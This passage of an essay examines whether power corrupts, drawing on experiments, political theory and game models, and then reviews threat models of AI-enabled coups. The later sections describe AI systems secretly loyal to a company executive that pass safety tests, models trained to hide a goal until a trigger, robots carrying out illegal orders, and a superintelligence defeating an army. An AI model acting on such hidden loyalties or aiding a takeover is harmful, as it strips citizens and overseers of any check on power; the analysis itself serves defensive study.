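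Results on whether power makes people more or less helpful are mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled experiments that briefly made people feel powerful. When others could see what participants did, feeling powerful increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect. When nobody could see, it reduced helping by 0.37 standard deviations, although the margin of error just included zero. Only 23 of the 106 results came from experiments where it was clear whether others could see, so more data could easily change these figures. If the difference is real, powerful people's generosity depends partly on being seen by people whose opinion matters to them.

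Some findings count against the idea that power corrupts. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power encouraged kind acts more than status did when those acts could not improve the helper's standing. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* found that people with less power told more lies to promote themselves.

Overall, the experiments support a weaker claim than Acton's dictum. Power makes selfish behaviour somewhat more common on average, especially when the prize is large, but many people resist it and some behave better. No experiment gave anyone absolute power or lasted long enough to show what thirty years of ruling does to a person.

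### Who wants a government job

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested whether dishonest people are drawn to government. They asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times and report the numbers, and paid them more for higher ones. No single report could prove that a student had lied, but 34% of the students reported totals that an honest person would exceed less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

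A dice game may not reveal much about real corruption, so Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance had been checked by inspectors at random over two years. Nurses who reported totals above the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. But the nurses as a group cheated much less than the students, with only 9% reporting totals in the suspicious range. So working for the Indian government had not obviously made the nurses more dishonest than the students, though the two groups differed in many other ways.

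India selects officials mainly through competitive exams. The exams probably don't affect how honest the chosen officials are, because the link between cheating and wanting a government job was about equally strong among more and less able students.

Wang warned that the results might not apply in other countries (Riley 2013, *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service*), and they did not apply in Denmark. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues 2018) tested 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen, who can choose fairly freely between public and private careers. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported the number they had thought of, earning money if the reported number matched the roll.

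An honest student matches one time in six. A student who cheats in a share $\theta$ of the rounds always matches in those, so the chance of a match is $\frac{1}{6} + \frac{5}{6}\theta$. Barfort and colleagues turned this round to estimate each student's cheating from the number of matches, $Y$:

$$\theta = \frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{Y}{40} - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

A student with 20 matches out of 40 would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Luck makes the estimate rough for any one person, but the errors should average out across a group.

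Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Individuals varied widely, with about one in six hardly cheating and roughly one in five cheating almost every time.

Money seems to explain part of the Danish pattern. The more dishonest students cared more about wages, and Danish public jobs pay less than private ones. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at different hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. This complicates the case for preventing corruption by paying officials more. The same motive could explain the Indian result, if dishonest students there expected bribes to make up for a low official salary.

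The honesty of the people a government attracts doesn't always match how corrupt it is. Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues, in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, studied 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found that they cheated more where national corruption was higher. But this could be because people in general cheat more in those countries. Gans-Morse and colleagues found that more honest students at elite Russian universities tended to prefer public-service jobs, as in Denmark, even though corruption is widespread in Russia. And when researchers handed in "lost" wallets at reception desks in 40 countries, public employees were about as likely as private ones to contact the owner.

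The kind of people who enter government therefore varies by place and seems to depend on what the job offers. This is only indirect evidence about tyrants, because wanting a job in a district office is very different from wanting to rule a country. A violent struggle for power probably selects for ruthlessness much more strongly than a job application does. An election may select for people who appear trustworthy, including at least some who are.

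### What frightened rulers do

There is good evidence that circumstances affect how corruptly ordinary officials behave. Benjamin Olken (2007) ran an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, which normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. He made an audit certain in randomly chosen villages, and missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. The villages were otherwise similar, so the difference must have come from the threat of being caught and not from the character of the people in charge.

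The evidence about rulers is weaker because researchers can't assign coups at random. Governments respond to challenges with repression so regularly that the political scientist Christian Davenport, in a 2007 review, called the pattern a law. This fits the claim that insecure rulers behave worse, though repression also provokes challenges.

The AI alignment researcher Seth Herd made a broader version of this claim in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), arguing that most historical cruelty had practical motives. Most monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. Russian nobles seem to have treated their serfs worst when they faced financial ruin, though Herd says everything he knows about serfdom came from asking AI models. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese because he wanted rubber.

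These examples are about several different things. Leopold was greedy, but he was in little danger from the Congolese or anyone else. He treated the Belgians, who had a parliament and a constitution, far better than the Congolese, who had neither. The essay grew out of a debate between Herd and cousin_it, who defended cheap weapons in "The argument that widespread weapons and tools protect the governed". cousin_it takes Leopold's different treatment of the two peoples as evidence that abuse depends on the difference in power between ruler and subject, which seems the better reading of this case.

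The danger of being killed after losing office gives a ruler a reason to do almost anything to stay, whereas the danger of being punished for abusing the office gives a ruler a reason to behave. An elected president who can expect to retire comfortably after losing an election faces little of the first danger and a good deal of the second.

Soviet history offers some support for this distinction. Under Stalin, losing a political struggle often meant being shot. Khrushchev sent his defeated rival Malenkov to manage a power station, and when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. The government also killed far fewer of its citizens in these years than it had under Stalin. Much else had changed too, but the example suggests that rulers can become less dangerous when they can survive defeat, without anybody's power becoming absolute.

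### Herd's case for a secure ruler

Herd draws a more radical conclusion. He thinks competition for power corrupts people, but that secure, absolute power would improve most of them. He has in mind one person who commands an obedient superintelligence and has no rivals left. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most people are basically good, in the sense that they wish others well more than they wish them ill.
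2. The people who reach the top are only modestly worse than average.
3. Circumstances shape how people behave and, over time, what kind of people they are.
4. Past rulers did harm mainly because of rivalry, greed and bad information.
5. A ruler with an honest superintelligent adviser would have no rivals, no material needs and excellent information.
6. Most such rulers would therefore behave well, and become better people over decades or centuries.

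The opening premise sets a low standard of goodness because Herd doesn't think the ruler needs to be very good. People today give little to strangers partly because they have to give something up to do so. A ruler whose machines could make everyone richer than a king would only have to ask the machines to do it, and could still keep several galaxies for private use.

Herd points out that many deaths under dictatorships came from mistakes. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and did it by slaughtering so many animals that output later collapsed. Mao's campaign against sparrows seems to have been a similar error. Officials who fear or flatter a ruler have reasons to hide such mistakes, whereas an honest superintelligence would report them.

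The last step relies on reflection. The ruler would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, would probably ask the AI whether they had a point, and would have centuries to think about the answer. Herd expects most people to end up near libertarian utilitarianism, leaving others free and caring about their welfare while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He uses "purify" to mean that a ruler's beliefs and values would become more coherent, which is good only if they were mostly good to begin with.

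He estimates a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good result, and a 1 to 10% chance of a very bad one. The worst case is a sadist who would not improve however safe or happy they became. A decent ruler might also make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, such as ignoring the suffering of sentient AI systems. Or they might want something strange, such as an empty universe to be alone in.

These figures are guesses. Herd says his uncertainty is large and that he found almost no other careful analysis of the subject. He does not call the arrangement safe, and would rather nobody built such AI until people understood it better. He also prefers a small cooperative group to one ruler, and ideally a group directed by the public. A 10% risk of a horrible future would be intolerable if there were a good alternative, so his case depends heavily on the claim that spreading such powerful AI would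 be worse ("When one corrupt person can harm everyone" examines that claim).

The Swiss experiments are some evidence against Herd's argument. The leaders were completely secure, because their followers could not punish, replace or even identify them, but they still became greedier as their power grew. Herd could fairly reply that these leaders were students who still wanted money, while his ruler would already have everything money can buy. The experiments tested security without abundance, so abundance is a very important part of his argument.

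### Replies to Herd

Several readers doubted that removing the motives for harm makes a person good. One objected that the powerful people in Herd's examples hurt others for profit or pleasure, as bad people do, whereas a decent person walks past a weaker person's purse every day without stealing it. On this view, a noble who ruined families for a little extra income cared little about them and would presumably hurt them again for some other small gain.

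Herd answered that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could produce anything. This answers the objection for food, houses and spaceships, but not for things that stay scarce however rich the ruler becomes, such as obedience, admiration, or the love of a particular person. A ruler who cared only slightly about others might do them a lot of harm to get these.

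Status is the clearest example. Another reader observed that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might reshape a whole culture to protect his reputation. Herd accepted that this was a real concern, but thought it much milder than a ruler's fear that usurpers will torture his family. He added that the easiest way to be admired is to give people what they want. A ruler could also have the AI make everybody think highly of him, which Herd thought need not do much harm in itself.

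That last remark is a large concession, because subjects whose opinions the ruler had engineered might be happy but could no longer recognise his mistakes or want to correct them. This would be a serious loss for governance even if the ruler were kind, and it would lock in any errors he had already made.

A different objection is that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because something goes wrong in their lives, and an all-powerful ruler could avoid anything unpleasant. The reader who made this argument imagined a three-year-old ruler who got every wish and faced challenges only on request. The child would probably not grow into the best version of itself. An adult ruler might be curious enough to seek moral growth one day, but he might first alter his mind in some other way that made him lose interest in it.

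Herd replied that his argument does not need the ruler's values to change, because an average person's existing goodwill would be enough. This makes the argument simpler but gives up much of what made it distinctive. If power doesn't have to improve anyone, the outcome depends almost entirely on who gets power, and Herd agrees that people with malevolent personalities are overrepresented among the powerful.

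The same reader argued that a ruler who talks to a superintelligent adviser every day for a century will probably come to share much of its outlook. An AI that cares about consistency might gently point out contradictions in the ruler's views until he became a utilitarian. Another might persuade him, perhaps truthfully, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist. The company or government that trained the adviser could then influence the future more than the ruler does.

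cousin_it doubts that the ruler would accept an honest adviser at all, since rulers have always wanted yes-men. Herd's answer is that a superintelligence would be too capable to flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember having asked. He thinks someone strong-willed enough to seize control of the world would be unlikely to choose such an obvious form of weakness. But he also admits that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to request flattery explicitly.

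History supports cousin_it's view here. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that was causing a famine. Mao dismissed him, and the famine got worse. Mao was therefore partly responsible for his own ignorance, and he could punish people for telling him the truth because he was so powerful. An obedient superintelligence would be just as easy to silence as Peng was, even though it would be harder to refute.

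Herd's argument is still useful because it shows that we can't infer exactly how a perfectly secure ruler would behave from the history of insecure ones. But it gives little reason to expect a secure ruler to behave better. His best-supported premise is that circumstances affect behavior, and the circumstances he describes also remove every outside reason to behave well.

### What follows for spreading power

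If power itself makes people worse, spreading technology should help as long as it reduces the power people have over each other. The greedy leaders in Switzerland had followers who could not refuse. If those followers had been able to leave with their share, the leaders would have had much less power to abuse.

Spreading powerful technology widely may have a small downside. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 154 studies and found that feeling powerful explained people's behaviour better than having power did. If billions of people had excellent AI assistants, they might all feel powerful and show a little less restraint, even if none of them could command anyone.

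If the main problem is that bad people seek power, spreading technology widely has more mixed effects. Nobody has to fight for something that everyone gets, so the typical owner is an ordinary person rather than someone who fought their way to the top. Each bad owner also has a smaller share of the total power. But wide distribution gives power to people who would never have come close to ruling a country, including those too unpopular, disorganised or openly cruel to attract followers. Giving each person a small share limits how much a thief can steal, but it is a poor defence against someone who can do enormous damage with that share.

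The claim that people's situations affect how corruptly they behave has the best evidence. Audits reduced theft in Indonesia, a larger prize produced more greed in Switzerland, and even the selection of officials seems to respond to what the jobs pay. The implications for spreading technology widely depend on the situations people end up in.

Herd fears that spreading the most powerful AI would put everyone in the position of an insecure king. If striking first might win everything, even decent people will feel pressure to do it and will find reasons to believe their rivals deserve it. Spreading power would then make people behave worse without changing their character. This is plausible when a technology favours attackers and the winner can keep what they take, but less so when attacks usually fail or gain little. For example, any Hadza man could kill another who was asleep, but no one could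 use poisoned arrows to take over the camp and keep it.

Wide distribution also gives more people the means to do what Olken's auditors did, which was to check where the money went and report any that was missing. A bus driver with a good AI assistant might be able to read a city's accounts, compare them with the state of its roads and explain any discrepancy to a journalist. That would make officials' jobs less secure and improve their behaviour, as long as the journalist can publish the story and officials who lose their jobs are not killed.

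## How corruptible rulers have been restrained, and what automation changes

An auditor who finds missing money achieves little if nobody acts on the report. Premise 3, that other people check the abuses of the corruptible, therefore holds only if those people have both the means and a reason to act. Constitutions are meant to provide both, but rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers has often restrained them at least as much.

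### Ambition against ambition

James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, defended the proposed constitution of the United States on the assumption that ambitious people would run it. He wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." Since they are not, he argued, a government has to be strong enough to control the governed, but it also has to be made to control itself. Madison relied mainly on elections to restrain the government, but thought experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were needed too.

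Madison's main precaution was to give officials in each branch of government the power to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use it. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work ends up with a less important job, so even a vain and greedy senator has a reason to object. This works only if the president doesn't choose the senators or set their pay. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it in two. The state and federal governments would also watch each other.

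The design is weakest when an official's ambitions depend on something other than the office. A legislator who needs the president's party to win re-election may gain more by helping the president than by defending the legislature. In Venezuela in 2004, Hugo Chávez's allies in the National Assembly enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with his supporters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher calls Venezuela the best example of an "executive coup", in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time.

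Constitutions also tend not to last. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of 16 years. At a constant rate of failure, one in eight would survive 48 years.

Madison worried about oppressive majorities as well as oppressive rulers. His remedy was a large country with so many interests and religious sects that a majority could seldom unite to oppress anyone. The case for distributing technology widely is similar, because it also relies on the number and variety of independent groups and doesn't require any of them to be virtuous. Madison's remedy did not protect everyone. The first American census, in 1790, counted almost 700,000 enslaved people. The divisions that keep groups from uniting against a minority may also keep them from uniting against a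 ruler.

### When citizens will resist together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models that difficulty as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The numbers here follow the experimental version in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), except for the starting amounts and the cost of resisting, which are illustrative.

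In each round the ruler starts with 6 points, and two citizens, Ana and Ben, start with 8 each. The ruler can rob a citizen of 6 points but gains only 3, because the rest are destroyed. A citizen who resists loses 1 point whether or not the resistance works. It works only if both citizens resist, and the ruler then ends the round with nothing.

Suppose the ruler robs both citizens. If neither resists, the ruler ends up with 12 points and the citizens with 2 each. If both resist, they keep 7 each. A citizen who resists alone ends up with 1. If Ana thinks Ben will resist with probability $p$, she expects $7p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 6p$ points from resisting and 2 from staying out. She does better by resisting whenever $p$ is above one in six, so robbing everybody at once is risky for the ruler.

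A shrewder ruler robs only Ana and gives Ben 1 of the 3 points. The payoffs are then as follows, in the order ruler, Ana, Ben:

| | Ben stays out | Ben resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays out** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **Ana resists** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

Ben gets 9 points by staying out, whatever Ana does, and at most 8 by resisting. Ana can see this, so she doesn't resist either. The ruler gains 2 points compared with leaving everyone alone, but the three of them together lose 3.

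Ben may choose differently if the game continues. Suppose one betrayal would end all cooperation between the citizens, after which the ruler would rob both of them in every round. If a point in the next round is worth $\delta$ points now, Ben should resist when

$$7 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 9 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq \frac{1}{4}$. Ben doesn't have to care about Ana at all. He only has to give some weight to his own future and believe that his safety depends on hers.

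The repeated game also has a stable outcome in which the ruler robs Ana forever and Ben keeps taking his share. Which outcome people reach depends on what they expect of each other, so Weingast thought citizens had to agree on what counts as a violation. If Ben believes that people of Ana's religion have no right to own land, he won't see the seizure of her farm as a threat to his own. A constitution can help by listing the violations in advance. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this idea to law in general. They argue that ordinary people can enforce rules without a central enforcer if they share a clear, stable standard for what deserves punishment, but they say they don't yet know how to create such an order where none exists.

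Weingast applied the model to England's revolution of 1688. Earlier in the 1680s, the Crown had attacked one party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then alienated the Tories too, partly by giving Catholics posts that the law barred them from holding. Leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things the Crown must not do, such as keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, which made it easier for both parties to recognise any later violation.

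Cason and Mui's experiments suggest that repetition alone protects citizens only weakly. The students playing leaders still robbed one citizen and paid off the other at least half the time, partly because leaders can use repetition too. In one set of games where the robbery persisted, only the paid-off citizen resisted in the opening round in nine cases. In eight of those, the leader robbed that citizen next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the citizens' labels so that leaders couldn't tell who had resisted, paid-off citizens resisted significantly more.

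Private messages between the citizens also helped. In an earlier experiment without repeated groups, Cason and Mui found that messages raised the share of cases with no robbery from 7% to between 25% and 37%. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that communication also helped when groups rather than individuals made each decision.

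Widespread technology can provide both private messages and anonymity, so these results give premise 3 some support. They also show why a ruler would want to take both away. A ruler who can read the messages and identify the resisters can go back to punishing them one by one, with penalties much worse than losing a few dollars in a laboratory.

### People who can refuse an order

James II also lost because several of his army officers, including John Churchill, defected to William. A ruler can't personally arrest a thousand protesters, so he needs other people to agree to do it.

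Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, modelled this dependence. An official who carries out an illegal order takes the risk that the ruler will fall and a later government will punish those responsible. The expected cost to official $i$ is

$$t(\bar{e}) \cdot s \cdot K(e_i)$$

where $t$ is the chance that the ruler loses power, $s$ is the chance that the official is then held to account, and $K$ is the penalty, which rises with the official's own effort, $e_i$. The chance of the ruler falling depends on $\bar{e}$, the average effort of all the officials, because a ruler is safer when everyone works hard at repression.

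An official's risk of being tried for obeying an illegal order depends on what other officials do. Suppose half of the officers who beat up protesters would face trial if the regime fell. If everybody obeys and the regime has a 10% chance of falling, each officer who beats protesters has a 5% chance of being tried. If most officers stall and the regime's chance of falling rises to 60%, the risk for those who obey is 30%. The same officer might reasonably obey in the first situation and call in sick in the second. A ruler who expects officials to carry out an illegal policy badly may prefer a legal one that they will carry out well. Human rights laws can help even when courts are weak, because officials can use them to predict which orders others are likely to resist.

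In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. Other commanders took his place, the army killed hundreds of people or more, and Xu went to prison. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during a coup. Other units also held back, which left the plotters without people willing to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

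Plotters can also take advantage of soldiers' uncertainty about each other. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that most soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army may be enough even if the rest prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that their comrades do too. The need for soldiers protects a democracy best when soldiers expect one another to defend it, as they generally do in long-established democracies.

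### How many supporters a ruler needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, a general account of whom a ruler has to please. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders with large coalitions put more effort into policies that benefit the public, while leaders with small ones concentrate on private rewards for their supporters.

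The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend, in a country where a $1 billion road network would be worth $500 to each of 20 million people. If the ruler needs the support of only a thousand generals and officials, each could receive $1 million in cash, which they would much prefer to the roads. If the ruler needs 10 million voters, each could receive only $100, so they would prefer the roads. Supporters would value the two options equally if the ruler needed two million of them, and the ruler can be equally selfish in all these cases.

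The size of the selectorate, the group from which a ruler can draw supporters, also matters. If a ruler needs a thousand supporters and can choose them from millions of people, each supporter is easy to replace and so has a strong reason to stay loyal. The theory fits Leopold II, who needed the cooperation of Belgium's parliament but not the consent of the Congolese.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) argues that the claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects rests on a statistical method that was biased because it left out relevant variables. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* adds that the theory's two concepts are hard to apply to dictatorships with no meaningful formal rules for who takes over. Rulers very plausibly pay more attention to people they need, but it would be unwise to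 rely on the theory to predict how many roads a country will build.

Needing supporters can also lead a ruler to accept limits. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who is tempted to break costly promises to past supporters. Sensible people won't risk their lives for a leader who can cheat them after the victory. In the model, the leader can recruit more support by gathering supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheated any of them. He agrees to this out of self-interest, and the agreement works as a small constitution.

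### Replacing the people who could refuse

Advanced AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. All three depend on AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

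One way is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. This could begin legitimately. A president is already commander-in-chief, so a military contractor might build robots that obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. During a war scare, the army might deploy them before anyone settled that question. Even a careful designer would struggle to say what a robot should do when a president and a supreme court disagree about whether an order is legal.

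Using robots to carry out orders removes the restraint that Dragu and Polborn described. A robot has no career or family and does not fear prison, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it from carrying out an illegal order. The ruler no longer has to choose between a legal policy that people will carry out well and an illegal one that they may sabotage. Human engineers might still refuse to build or repair the robots, but AI may eventually do that work too. The ruler also does not have to automate the whole army, because coup plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

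Loyal machines also shrink the winning coalition, possibly to a handful of technicians and later to nobody. The ruler would then have no reason to offer supporters a court like Myerson's. Davidson et al. point out that a dictator could replace even those who helped with the coup. A general who helps a president automate the army therefore gives up bargaining power. Selfish insiders thus have a good reason to object early, while the president still needs them, although each may hope someone else will take the risk.

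Automation could also weaken the bargaining power that taxpayers have had since the medieval parliaments. Governments that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, and a government that could live on taxes from a few AI companies might do the same.

### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at the company that builds them. The executive might tell the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which could pass it on to the systems they help design. Years later, army robots designed by these systems could pass every safety test and still obey the executive. Researchers have already trained AI models to conceal a goal until a particular cue appears, though in current models this behaviour is fairly crude and hard to insert without colleagues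 noticing.

Hidden loyalties undermine the agreement that Weingast's citizens need, because people can't agree to resist a violation they can't see. They also defeat Madison's requirement that each branch of government have "a will of its own". A court, a ministry and an army might have separate budgets and rival leaders but all rely on systems that serve the same person. Not every system would have to be compromised. Davidson suggests that it could be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

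Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. They might use it to hack the army's machines, design weapons in secret, or out-argue and outmanoeuvre everyone else within the law. Such access would remove the rough balance that lets ambitious rivals check each other. Madison wanted each branch's means of defence to be "commensurate to the danger of attack". A legislature advised by ordinary lawyers would have trouble meeting that standard against a president advised by millions of copies of a superhuman AI lawyer.

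A mild form of exclusive access has already occurred. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure their software. The precaution was sensible, but it let a private company decide who got help with their defences first. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards, so the delay was only about two months. Forethought warns that such a delay could matter much more once AI does most AI research, because AI might then improve enormously in a few months.

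The three dangers reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties from auditors with weaker tools, and a president could use it to plan how to get personally loyal robots into the army.

### What widespread technology can replace

Forethought accepts part of the case for wide distribution. If everyone had the same powerful capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Giving the public access is an obvious way to counter leaders' exclusive access, as long as the public gets systems nearly as good as the leaders' and can afford to run enough of them.

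Wide access to AI would help less against hidden loyalties in the AI systems themselves. Independent experts with excellent AI could search for them, but they would need to examine a system's internals and training data, not just chat with it. If everyone's assistant came from the same compromised company, wide distribution would spread the problem. To guard against hidden loyalties, people need control of the technology, or at least auditors who have it.

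Wide distribution does least to replace people's ability to refuse. In August 1980, striking workers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and strikes spread across Poland. The government signed an agreement within weeks, allowing independent trade unions, because it needed the ships, coal and buses that the strikers had stopped producing. If every worker had owned a brilliant AI assistant, they could have organised faster and caught more of the government's lies. But if robots had been building the ships, the government could have let the workers stay at home indefinitely. (Citizens might still deter a ruler by being dangerous, as cousin_it argued about guns, but that depends on weapons and not on being needed.)

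If citizens owned the robots, they might regain some of this leverage, since a ruler who wanted ships would have to bargain with many owners. But a confiscated robot may work just as well for the ruler, whereas a conscripted welder can work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or run away. Ownership therefore protects people only if they can defend the robots or make them useless to a ruler who seizes them, and if the ruler can't build more.

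A ruler who no longer needs citizens could also threaten their communication tools. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, found that whether leaders facing revolution try to buy off the public or suppress freedoms that help opponents organise, such as assembly and information, depends partly on where the government gets its money. Leaders who live on oil or foreign aid can more easily suppress these freedoms, because they lose little when the economy suffers. Similarly, a ruler with an automated economy would lose much less by shutting down everybody's assistants than a ruler who needed people to use them at work.

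Wide distribution therefore supports premise 3 most strongly while rulers still depend on people. Better tools for noticing abuse and coordinating a response could then make refusal more effective. Once rulers no longer depend on people, citizens would need another source of leverage. One possibility is AI that refuses illegal orders, which "Proposals for keeping powerful technology evenly spread" discusses.

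### Whether superintelligence would end liberal democracy

Some people who worry about AI make the stronger claim that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, no matter who built it and even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. They argue that democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and that superintelligence would destroy that balance.

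Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats the army. Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, and DARPA refuses. Elections might continue, but only because the head of the programme allowed them. Proponents of this argument think democracy could survive if AI advanced slowly and many people had it, or if the superintelligence reliably refused to violate people's rights. They consider the slow, widely shared path unlikely and think spreading such AI would create too many other dangers.

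Critics reply that the argument assumes one group will gain decisive control before anyone else can respond. They expect companies, governments and other groups to compete, and more of democracy to survive than the argument predicts, though perhaps less than most people would like.

The DARPA story leaves out the people the head of the programme would need in order to become dictator. Any of these engineers, guards and power-station workers could warn the president or refuse to help. The plan becomes much easier if AI has already taken over their jobs, so the danger depends on how many people the head of the programme still needs as well as on how far ahead the AI is. "Why the same technology does not give everyone the same capability" examines how large a lead somebody would need.

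But a contested outcome would not necessarily be democratic. If two AI companies fought for control of a country using robots from their own factories, they would need little from the public, unlike medieval kings at war. Each might prevent the other from ruling alone while citizens had no effective way to vote either out.

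## Why equally armed people can still be dominated

Premise 2 is that equal access to a technology gives people roughly equal usable power. Companies with robot armies would have far more force than any citizen, so the premise should also be tested in a more favourable case. Suppose everyone on Earth has the same AI assistant, the same computers to run it on and the same skill in using it, and nobody can switch off anyone else's assistant. Could some people still dominate the others?

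Thomas Hobbes thought in *Leviathan* (1651) that people were naturally so close to equal that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or "by confederacy with others". (The section "When one corrupt person can harm everyone" deals with plots.) Foragers band together to control bullies, but equals can also band together to rob. If ten villagers own identical rifles, six of them can take the land of the other four. None of the six is stronger than any of the four, but only the six have agreed to act together. Alliances matter more when everyone has the same weapons, because fewer other differences can decide who wins.

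Hobbes thought that people of equal ability were still in danger from one another. If two equally able people want the same field, both can hope to get it, and each has reason to fear that the other will strike first. He wanted everyone to submit to a single sovereign, which would concentrate power instead of spreading it.

This can happen even if most people are peaceful. Hobbes thought that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others, he thought, would be content within modest bounds but can't survive for long by defence alone. *War or peace?* (2006) takes up this distinction and criticises theories of anarchy in which everyone has the same preferences about fighting, cooperating and exploiting. Universal cooperation is the first choice of its moderates, but not of its dominators. A few dominators could therefore make many moderates behave more aggressively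 than they would like.

### What a lead is worth

Economists describe fights with a *contest function*, which turns each side's resources into its chance of winning:

$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sides' resources, and $p$ is the first side's chance of victory, or its share if they divide the prize. The exponent $m$ is *decisiveness*, or how strongly an advantage in resources turns into victory. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied such functions to battles, elections, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. The stronger side's chance of winning depends on $m$ like this:

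| Stronger side's resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 51% | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| Twice as much | 59% | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Ten times as much | 76% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

If everybody has the same technology, an alliance of twenty people has twice the resources of an alliance of ten. When $m$ is 1, the ten still win a third of the time, which might make the twenty hesitate. When $m$ is 4, the ten win only one time in seventeen.

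Guns can give the larger side a great advantage. The engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) analysed battles in which every fighter can aim at any enemy and shoots at a steady rate. Each side then loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If the two sides have $A$ and $B$ equally skilled fighters, $A^2 - B^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. If twenty riflemen fight ten equally good ones to the end, about $\sqrt{20^2 - 10^2} \approx 17$ of the twenty survive, so they lose only three people while killing ten. The larger of two equally skilled forces always wins in Lanchester's equations, which Hirshleifer treats as the extreme case in which $m$ is infinite.

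Real fights are messier. Hirshleifer thought the formula above suited an idealised battlefield with full information and nowhere to hide. One odd implication is that a side that spends nothing on fighting loses everything to an opponent who spends a penny. Where the weaker side has refuges, or the winner gets tired and can't find all the loot, he thought success should depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio:

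$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(B-A)}}$$

The number $k$ plays roughly the same role as $m$ did before. Hirshleifer used this version to analyze a contest between two people who are equally good at fighting, where the prize is worth 400 to the first and 100 to the second, and $k$ is 0.04. The first does best by spending about 66 on the fight. The second then does best by spending nothing, and gets about 7% of the prize.

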